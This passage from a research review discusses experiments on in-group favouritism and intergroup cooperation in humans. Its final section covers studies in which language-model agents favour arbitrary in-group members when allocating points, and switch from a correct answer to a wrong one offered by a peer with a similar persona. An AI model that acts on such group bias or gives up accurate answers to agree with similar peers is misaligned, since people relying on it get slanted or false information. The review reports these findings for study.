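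Some participants could meet only insiders at this stage, some only outsiders, and some could choose. The researchers expected those with a choice to stay within their group and cooperate mainly there. These participants preferred insiders, choosing outsiders only 37% of the time, although three of the five other participants were outsiders. But their contributions to the common fund increased over the rounds, while contributions declined among people who could meet only insiders.

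A few meetings with outsiders were enough because participants used those meetings to reward contributions to the common fund. They rarely rewarded outsiders for giving to their own group's fund, which benefits only that group's members. In simulations based on participants' choices, someone who always contributed to the common fund received 0.3 tokens more in rewards per round than someone who contributed to the group fund. But the contributor's own share of a gift to the common fund is 0.2 tokens smaller, so the net advantage was only about 0.1 tokens per round.

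This shows that people can prefer insiders and still sustain cooperation between groups, as long as they sometimes meet outsiders and can reward them. It also makes partial avoidance look less damaging than Xiao and Imada suggest. But the rewards were worth three times their cost, and the groups were tiny. Gross and colleagues note that in larger groups people might be less likely to meet an outsider who rewards them.

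Fu and colleagues also predicted that more groups lead to stronger bias, but no one seems to have tested this directly. Such a test would have to vary the number of groups while letting people move between them. The closest experiment is in *Increased complexity of social category markers leads to diverse rule-based categorizations*, where participants could "zap" other players. The players' colours formed two categories, several categories or a continuous gradient. The bias against dissimilar players persisted with two categories and with several, but faded over time with the gradient. These results do not suggest that adding categories strengthens bias, but zapping differs from withholding help, and the experiment did not study movement between groups.

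### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on agents built from large language models. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from strongly favouring one recipient to strongly favouring the other. When one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider, the agents' choices shifted from the middle towards the insider. The shift was statistically significant with all three sets of payoffs, but it disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted of humans. The agents gave up nothing when they allocated points, so the task measures whom they favour but doesn't test what they would sacrifice to help.

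Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested beliefs instead, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. They gave each agent a persona with details such as age, job and interests. The agent answered a question and then heard two different wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a dissimilar peer. Agents that had first answered correctly switched to the similar peer's answer much more often than to the dissimilar peer's. This gap grew as the two peers differed more in their similarity to the agent, and it nearly vanished when the researchers removed the persona descriptions. Both experiments measure existing bias in allocation or belief, not its evolution, since no agent reproduces or copies more successful agents. Wang and colleagues think models absorb the bias from human data. If so, the bias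 in models is not independent evidence of how favouritism arises.
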